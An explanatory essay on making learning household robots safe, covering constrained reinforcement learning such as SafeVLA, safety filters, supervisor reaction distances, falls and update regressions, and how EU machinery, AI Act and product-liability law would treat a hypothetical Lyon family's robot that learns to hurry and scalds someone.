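According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The company calls his allegations false and said it would discredit them in court. These reports cover the filing and Figure's response but no ruling, so the test results remain an allegation. Even if the results are accurate, they show how hard the robot can hit, not how often it would hit someone.

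To find that out, researchers would have to count injuries over many hours with people nearby. The published results for HIL-SERL and RECAP include no such count, and Tau's remotely controlled cleanings are too few to answer the question. Even if nobody had been hurt in 200 visits, the true rate could still be as high as about one injury per 67 visits, at 95% confidence.

### Training with a limit on harm

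Contact limits reduce the damage from a collision. Constrained reinforcement learning tries to make collisions and other hazards less frequent. At each step, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy that will

maximise J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost, and b is the limit. A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each violation, like the 100 points per collision in the room-crossing task, but would have to guess the right penalty. The constrained method adjusts it automatically. The robot learns from r − λ·c, where c is the cost and λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current penalty. After each round of training, the program updates it:

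λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − b))

The penalty weight, λ, rises while the robot's average number of safety violations exceeds the limit and falls once the average is below it. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a vision-language-action model in simulated homes. For the navigation task, the limit was about 2.3 violations per attempt, and α, which scales each change in λ, was 0.035. If the robot averages 11.6 violations, λ rises by about 0.32 in one update. If the average then drops to 1.9, λ falls by only about 0.015 in the next update, so most of the earlier increase remains.

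The researchers drew on a collection of 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. It received a cost of 1 each time it:

- got stuck or collided in a tight corner
- hit something it had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaged or displaced fragile things near its target
- knocked down a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table
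- touched dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations.

| Task | Success: FLaRe | Success: fixed penalty | Success: SafeVLA | Violations: FLaRe | Violations: fixed penalty | Violations: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 75.0% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
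| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 45.0% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 18.2 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA had 84% fewer violations per attempt than FLaRe, and its success rate averaged about three percentage points higher. The fixed penalty made the robot safer on two tasks but less successful at them. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, and none that met the limit on violations matched SafeVLA's success rate.

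In scenes designed to make the task impossible, SafeVLA also averaged fewer violations than FLaRe (2.2 versus 71.7). FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's often explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped. Stopping is useful in a home, where someone might ask for something the robot can't get, such as a mug that is in the dishwasher.

These are good results for protecting furniture and crockery, but they don't show that SafeVLA reduces injuries, since none of the five hazards is contact with a person. The robot still averaged eight violations each time it had to find and fetch something, and the average rose to 15 when the researchers changed the colours in the scenes. They transferred a policy to a physical robot with two arms and report that it avoided obstacles, but they don't give the number of successes or collisions.

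SafeVLA also had to encounter hazards to learn from them. A version trained in simple single rooms without the deliberately placed hazards had 5.0 violations per attempt on the navigation task, compared with 1.9 for the full method. In the full training, the average cost took about a million steps to fall below the limit. A physical robot taking ten actions a second would have to move continuously for about 28 hours to complete that many steps, and it would be breaking things for much of that time.

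This kind of training therefore belongs in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods that learn constraints by direct trial and error. It trains the robot with a model that predicts video of an action's outcome and the safety cost, so the robot can learn from predicted accidents. The robot's safety would then depend on the accuracy of those predictions.

### What a limit on average cost permits

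A limit on average harm can still allow rare, serious injuries. Suppose the penalty is 1 for brushing against a chair and 1,000 for seriously injuring a child, and the limit is an average penalty of 1 per task. A robot that brushes against a chair in every task averages exactly 1 and meets the limit, but so does a robot that touches nothing in 999 tasks and seriously injures a child in the thousandth. At 20 tasks a day, the second robot would injure a child every 50 days.

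SafeVLA doesn't weight violations by severity, so the injury would count as 1. The second robot's average would then be 0.001, making it look a thousand times safer than the robot that brushes chairs.

Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of violations shows how a total can hide an increase in one category. Corners and unseen obstacles accounted for 96% of FLaRe's violations, and SafeVLA reduced these from 11.5 per attempt to 1.6. Violations involving dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 per attempt to 0.065. The paper describes reductions in every category, which is true only in comparison with the policy that training started from. Such small numbers could differ by chance, but even a real increase of this size would barely change the total, so a limit on the total would do little to prevent it.

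Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with more than ten violations. This is surprising given the average of 8.1 on the hardest task, and the analysis may have left that task out.

A separate limit for each hazard would help, because a robot couldn't make up for touching the stove by avoiding chairs. Engineers could also limit the average penalty for the worst 1% of tasks. That average is 1 for the robot that brushes chairs and 100 for the one that injures a child, so the limit could exclude the second robot. But the rare injury would still have to appear in the training data, or be predicted, to be included in the average.

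*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA's kind of training for enforcing only soft limits on expected cost. It trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay out of danger from its current position. If it can, the robot pursues the task, but near the boundary of these safe positions it learns to recover instead. *ShieldVLA* reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher, averaged over five benchmarks. This method addresses the trade-off between reward and harm more directly, but the network's estimate of the boundary can be wrong in an unfamiliar home.

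### Blocking an action before it happens

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot performs it. If the action would break a rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that wouldn't. The filter on the simulated table-cleaning robot worked on a similar principle, by removing actions that would ruin the task. For a physical arm, a simple rule is to limit how fast it approaches a person:

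approach speed ≤ α·(d − d_min)

Here d is the distance to the person and d_min is the closest the arm may come. With α = 1 per second and d_min = 10 centimetres, an arm 50 centimetres away may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second, and an arm 20 centimetres away at up to 0.1. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.3 metres per second, the filter leaves it unchanged at 50 centimetres and reduces it at 20.

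A safety filter applies its rule to every action, whereas constrained training only makes violations less likely on average. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such a filter because it can enforce explicit limits on a vision-language-action model without retraining it. A filter can also protect people as soon as learning begins, before the robot has any experience of what to avoid.

A safety filter that slows the robot near people can distort what the robot learns. Suppose the policy chooses a speed of 0.3 metres per second and the filter reduces it to 0.1. If the computer records the original choice, the critic will learn that moving fast near people is harmless. The computer should record the action the robot performed, or add a penalty whenever the filter changes an action. Otherwise the policy may come to depend on the filter and be dangerous without it.

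The bigger weakness is that a filter depends on accurate measurements of where people are. If the camera places a hand 10 centimetres further away than it is, the arm in this example can touch it. A person can also move faster than the rule allows for. Zanella and colleagues give the example of someone running into a robot that is standing still, which no limit on the robot's own movement can prevent. A robot with a filter therefore still needs contact limits, which reduce the harm when the filter's information is wrong.

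### How far the arm moves before a person can stop it

HIL-SERL and several related methods rely on someone to watch the robot and take over. The distance the arm travels after something goes wrong is

distance = v·(t_reaction + t_delay) + v² / 2a

where v is the arm's speed and a is how quickly it brakes. Suppose the supervisor needs one second to notice the problem and react, and the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared. For a remote supervisor, suppose the network adds 0.3 seconds in total, because the picture has to reach them and their command has to travel back. The last column adds two seconds of inattention.

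| Arm speed | Supervisor in the room | Remote supervisor | Remote and briefly distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 10 cm | 13 cm | 33 cm |
| 0.2 m/s | 20 cm | 26 cm | 66 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 53 cm | 68 cm | 168 cm |
| 1 m/s | 110 cm | 140 cm | 340 cm |

An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second would reach a child's hand 20 centimetres away in one second, which gives a supervisor in the room barely enough time to stop it and a remote supervisor too little. At 1 metre per second, the arm could reach anything near it before either supervisor could stop it. A faster reaction would shorten the distance the arm travels before stopping, but someone who has watched a robot fold towels for an hour is more likely to react slowly.

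The operators in the *Q-OIL* study mostly reacted to gradual setbacks, and a sudden swing of the arm gives no such warning. Takeovers are therefore better at preventing problems that develop slowly, such as a robot carrying a pan towards a room where children are playing.

Remote control can also fail, as it did when a Tau operator's equipment overheated. A remotely controlled robot therefore needs to stop by itself if it hasn't received a signal for a fraction of a second. But stopping can be the wrong response if the gripper has trapped someone's fingers, because locked joints would hold them there. Impedance control can instead let the arm go soft, which gives the person a chance to push it away.

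### Gentle mistakes

Some harmful actions can get past all of these protections. Suppose the humanoid in the *HomeBody* demonstration had gently handed over the wrong medicine. The contact forces would be low, and a filter based on distance would not block a handover that the person had asked for. A cost function that counts collisions would record zero. A remote supervisor might miss the error because the label is too small to read on the screen.

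The robot needs a check on what it is delivering. It could scan a medicine's barcode and compare it with the person's prescription, or be barred from handling medicine at all. Engineers would need similar rules for bleach, allergens and spoiled food, and they would have to think of each danger in advance. A language model could help identify dangers that nobody listed, but if it also chose the item, it could repeat its mistake when checking that choice.

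### Falls

A humanoid can injure someone by falling on them, even without any deliberate arm movement. If a 30-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, it releases about 177 joules, more than 3,000 times the 0.056 joules that the industrial limits allow for the forehead. Only part of that energy would go into a person it landed on, but even 1% would far exceed the limit.

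The protections that work for a robot arm are of limited use when a two-legged robot falls. An energy tank limits the energy that the controller adds through the motors, but in a fall the energy comes from gravity. A supervisor who presses stop may cause the fall, because a two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. An arm bolted to a bench doesn't have this problem, and a robot on a wide, heavy base with wheels has much less of it.

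*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers were working on controllers that can cope with falls and hardware failures, and that safety standards lagged behind the technology. Until falls are rare and well understood, keeping small children out of the room is a more dependable precaution than any learned behaviour.

### Behaviour that an update breaks

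A robot's neural network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks. Training the robot to fold towels better can therefore change how it closes a drawer, even if the new data contain no drawers. It might no longer stop when a hand is in the way.

An update can raise a robot's average test score while introducing dangerous new failures. Suppose the old version passes 900 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 930. The update may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 20 new ones. If one of the 20 is closing a drawer on someone's hand, the new version is worse on safety, which matters most. A company would notice this only by comparing the versions test by test.

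Short tests can also miss a new fault, since a robot that fails to stop for a hand 1% of the time will usually pass 50 tests in a row. Constrained training doesn't prevent such faults. The caution that SafeVLA learns is stored in the network's parameters, so a later round of training that rewards only success could weaken it.

Speed limits and filters that run outside the network stay the same when the network changes, which is a strong reason to keep them separate. For behaviour that only the network can provide, a company could keep a list of situations that the robot must always handle safely, and withhold any version that fails in one of them. It could then release the update to a few homes first and keep the old version ready in case the new one causes problems. A family whose robot retrained itself overnight could not safely test whether it would still avoid closing a drawer on someone's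 hand.

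## European law on robots that keep learning after sale

Suppose a family in Lyon buys a household robot in March 2027. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, clears the table and carries drinks. The owner, Marie, scores its work on her phone, and each night the robot adjusts its policy to earn higher scores. She dislikes waiting, so she gives it high scores when it hurries. By June it carries hot coffee much faster than it did on its first day, and one evening it scalds someone.

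Three European laws affect this robot. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements that the maker must meet before selling it, the AI Act adds requirements for some of the robot's software, and the Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injuries. The dates when these laws start to apply matter because several fall close to the sale.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, enters into force |
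| 9 December 2026 | Products first sold after this date come under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

### Machine or household appliance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers most powered assemblies with moving parts. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, give a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. Marie's robot does housework and has Wi-Fi, so its maker could argue that it is an appliance too.

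The regulation doesn't define a household appliance. The 2006 directive had a similar exclusion, and its official guide described appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking, which supports the maker. But the European Commission recognised a safety standard for personal care robots under that directive, which suggests that at least some home robots count as machinery. The Commission planned to publish a guide to the new regulation in the last quarter of 2026, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions.

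If Marie's robot is an appliance, its maker still has to make it safe. The EU's general rules on consumer products list learning functions among the factors to consider when assessing safety, but unlike the Machinery Regulation, they set no detailed limits on learning. The rest of the example assumes that the robot is machinery.

### What the robot may learn

The Machinery Regulation allows a robot to keep learning after sale, which it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Before the sale, the maker must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The assessment must also cover misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour, such as an owner rewarding the robot for speed.

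The maker must design the control system so that:

- the robot stays within its defined task and movement space
- neither the robot nor its operator can change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while it is learning
- people can correct the robot at any time
- foreseeable operating errors and malicious interference don't create hazards

The rule about settings most directly affects what Marie can teach the robot. Suppose her scores raise its speed when carrying hot coffee from 0.3 to 0.8 metres per second. If the higher speed could scald someone, the maker should have prevented the change. The maker could fix the limit at 0.3 metres per second for hot drinks and let the robot learn the rest of the task, such as which route to take.

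The regulation separately prohibits uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters where they could create a hazard, so a maker would gain little by arguing that a neural network's parameters are not "settings or rules". A better argument is that nobody can prove a learned policy will never do anything dangerous. The regulation allows for this by requiring makers to come as close to its objectives as the state of the art permits. This would not excuse the missing speed limit, because a speed limit is easy to build.

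The maker also cannot rely on Marie to watch the robot all day. The regulation requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, and it treats an emergency stop as a backup to other protection. Both rules make sense because a bored supervisor reacts slowly.

### When an outside body must check the robot

Makers can assess many machines themselves, but for certain categories they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. One such category is machinery in which a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, confirm that makers cannot assess these systems themselves.

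A safety function is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. Two designs of Marie's robot show how much depends on this definition:

- In the fixed design, a conventional sensor detects anyone nearby and a fixed program slows the arm. A neural network learns how to clear the table but can't change the speed limit. The learning doesn't require a notified body.
- In the learned design, a neural network detects people, decides how much to slow down and keeps adjusting to the household. The maker needs a notified body to assess that system, though not the rest of the robot.

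A robot's everyday behaviour can therefore change a great deal without outside assessment, as long as its safety functions stay fixed. This gives makers a financial reason to keep the two separate.

It is less clear whether a person detector needs outside assessment if the maker trains it before sale and then freezes it. The term "self-evolving" suggests that the system must still be changing, since otherwise "machine learning" would have been enough. But one reason for requiring outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and a frozen network can raise the same uncertainty. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery lists a sheet on these categories in its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* of May 2026, so the bodies that do the assessments have at least begun to agree on an approach.

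For the learned design, the notified body can examine a sample robot, approve the maker's quality system or check each robot individually. A sample shows only how the robot behaves when it leaves the factory. To judge how Marie's robot behaves in June, the body would also have to test how far feedback can change its safety function.

### When a change counts as a substantial modification

A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, including a new safety assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

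1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs a new guard or protective device that requires changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

| Change to the robot | Substantial modification? | Who is responsible under the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| It learns from Marie's scores as designed | No, because the maker planned for learning | The maker, through its original assessment |
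| The maker's unplanned update lets it use kitchen knives | Yes, if this requires a new protective device of the kind described | The maker, with a new assessment |
| A rental company removes the speed limit | Yes, if the same condition applies | The rental company, as a manufacturer |
| Marie removes the limit for her own use | Possibly | Marie is exempt from the manufacturer's duties |

The definition of substantial modification does not cover all dangerous learned behaviour. If the robot unexpectedly learns to swing its arm over the table, but a software patch can stop it without any new protective device, the change is not a substantial modification. The maker must still fix the robot if it no longer meets the safety requirements, and authorities can order action even against a compliant product that presents a risk. Without a new assessment to check for such dangers, both measures depend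 on somebody noticing the problem.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It originally applied alongside the Machinery Regulation, so the maker of a robot with high-risk AI would have had to meet the detailed requirements of both. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, the AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the Commission must now add the requirements for those systems to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, writes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that makers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

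A robot's AI system is high-risk if the robot needs a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. The Omnibus defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

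The network used to clear Marie's table is there for convenience, but it is probably a safety component, because its failure could make the robot throw hot coffee at someone. In the fixed design, the robot doesn't need a third-party assessment, so the network still isn't high-risk. In the learned design, the person detector is high-risk because it is a safety component and the robot does need that assessment.

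If the robot were legally an appliance, it might avoid the high-risk category even with a learned person detector, because makers of radio equipment can generally assess its physical safety themselves. Radio equipment remains under the AI Act's full high-risk rules, but the Omnibus disregards third-party assessments that a product needs only because of risks such as radio interference.

According to a summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements for high-risk AI systems in machinery must reflect the AI Act's rules on subjects including risk management, data and technical documentation. They must also cover monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The last two matter most for a robot that learns, because a test before sale can't show what its owner will teach it.

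The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as the AI Act's own rules for AI in products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is accurate if the Commission meets its deadline. Marie's robot, sold 17 months earlier, would normally not have to meet the new requirements.

### Defects in a product that learns

If a household robot scalds someone, the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 allows the injured person to claim compensation from the maker without proving that it was careless. They must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, so they can also claim against a company that supplied faulty software for the robot.

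A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Marie's robot was slow and careful when she bought it. Under the 1985 directive, its maker could have argued that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can send updates has that control. The maker could also argue that the speed limit was missing from the start, but that would admit a defect in the original design.

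The maker might instead claim that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. Member states can restrict this defence, and it would be weak here anyway, because Thomaz and colleagues had shown by 2006 that people give robots too much praise and use rewards in ways designers don't expect.

### If the owner's advice contributed to the injury

Marie's scores helped cause the scald, but how they affect a claim against the maker depends on who was hurt. The table applies only if a court finds the robot defective.

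| Injured person | Effect of Marie's feedback on the claim |
|---|---|
| A guest | None, although the maker may seek a contribution from Marie under national law |
| Marie | The court may reduce or refuse compensation if she was at fault |
| Marie's young child | None under the directive, because the fault was Marie's and not the child's |

If the injury costs €20,000 and the court considers Marie 25% at fault, the guest can recover the full €20,000 from the maker, but Marie would receive €15,000 if she were injured instead. If her child taught the robot to hurry, the child's fault could also reduce Marie's compensation, because she is responsible for the child.

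Marie's scores would be hard to call a fault if the maker invited her to give them and never explained the danger. The case against her would be stronger if she had ignored a clear warning or bypassed the speed limit. But a warning doesn't fully protect the maker, because the Machinery Regulation requires makers to remove hazards by design where possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk.

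The guest could also sue Marie. French law can hold the keeper of an object liable for damage it causes even if the keeper was not at fault, while other countries may require the guest to prove that she was careless. The Commission proposed a directive to harmonise some rules on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so the result will still vary between countries.

The outcome of the case may depend on the evidence available. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of self-evolving machines to enable recording of how software-based safety systems make decisions, and to keep the data for a year. An injured person normally has three years to claim under the Product Liability Directive, so the data may be gone before they claim. The data also need not include Marie's scores, which would show how the robot learned to hurry.

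The regulation reserves these records for showing authorities that the machine complies. Under the directive, however, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the robot was defective if the maker refuses. It is unclear how courts will reconcile the two rules. A maker that kept a separate history of feedback and policy versions could better explain what happened, but that history would also record a good deal about the household.

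### ISO 13482 and robots that balance

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things; robots that physically assist people, such as wearable supports; and robots that carry passengers. Marie's robot is a mobile servant. The standard excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour.

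ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, already addresses wrong decisions by autonomous robots. Designers can make decisions more reliable or limit the harm from wrong ones. For Marie's robot, that could mean recognising hot drinks more accurately or using a lidded cup. But the 2014 edition predates vision-language-action models and barely covers policies that change after sale. A draft revision, circulating by 2025, widens the title from "personal care robots" to "service robots".

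Following a standard can make approval easier. If the EU has listed the standard under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its first such list, according to the Machinery Expert Group. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (September 2026) dealt with standards for the old directive. Until new standards are available, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology, to avoid liability.

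Balancing robots need different rules for stopping. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped, which would make a two-legged robot fall over. It allows the power to stay on if the machine's operation requires this and the stop is monitored, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. Designers still have to decide what a humanoid should do if it loses its balance beside a child.

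In 2025, an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that actively keep their balance on legs or wheels. The standard covers industrial robots, so a home humanoid would need further rules even after it is published. Research offers limited help, since most of the studies Sárosi reviewed concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with standards.

### Flexible rules or fixed safety functions

The machinery amendment to the AI Act was proposed late and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. Germany and companies including Siemens and ASML lobbied hard for the amendment, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). They objected to overlapping rules for industrial AI. Such overlap also matters for small robot makers, since two assessments of one machine can cost more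 without finding more faults. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation.

Makers of home robots can also argue that strict rules could cause injuries that a learning robot would have avoided. A person detector that learns from a particular home might recognise a toddler behind a chair when a conventional sensor would not. If each improvement required months of assessment, families would have to keep using the worse detector during that time.

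The safety engineer answers that the same detector could also get worse. It might miss one person in 10,000 at first and, after a month in a home with few visitors, one in 1,000. The family would be unlikely to notice before someone got hurt. A fixed safety function keeps the behaviour that engineers tested, and the maker can still improve it through tested updates.

For safety functions, the engineers have the better case, because an untested change puts people at risk immediately. The makers' case is stronger for ordinary tasks, where a mistake might leave a mug on the wrong shelf. The Machinery Regulation roughly follows this division, but the two categories overlap, as with Marie's coffee. Carrying a cup is an ordinary task, but a hot drink makes it a safety matter too, so a fixed limit has to cover more than the distance to the nearest person.

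### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the notified-body requirement for learned safety functions in household robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission normally doesn't approve consumer products before sale, though companies must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. Makers can follow voluntary standards, such as UL 3300 for service robots. Compensation depends mainly on state law, which varies in how an owner's fault affects a claim and whether software counts as a product. An American version of Marie's robot could therefore go on sale without an outside assessment even if its person detector kept learning, and what it had learned might first be examined in court.
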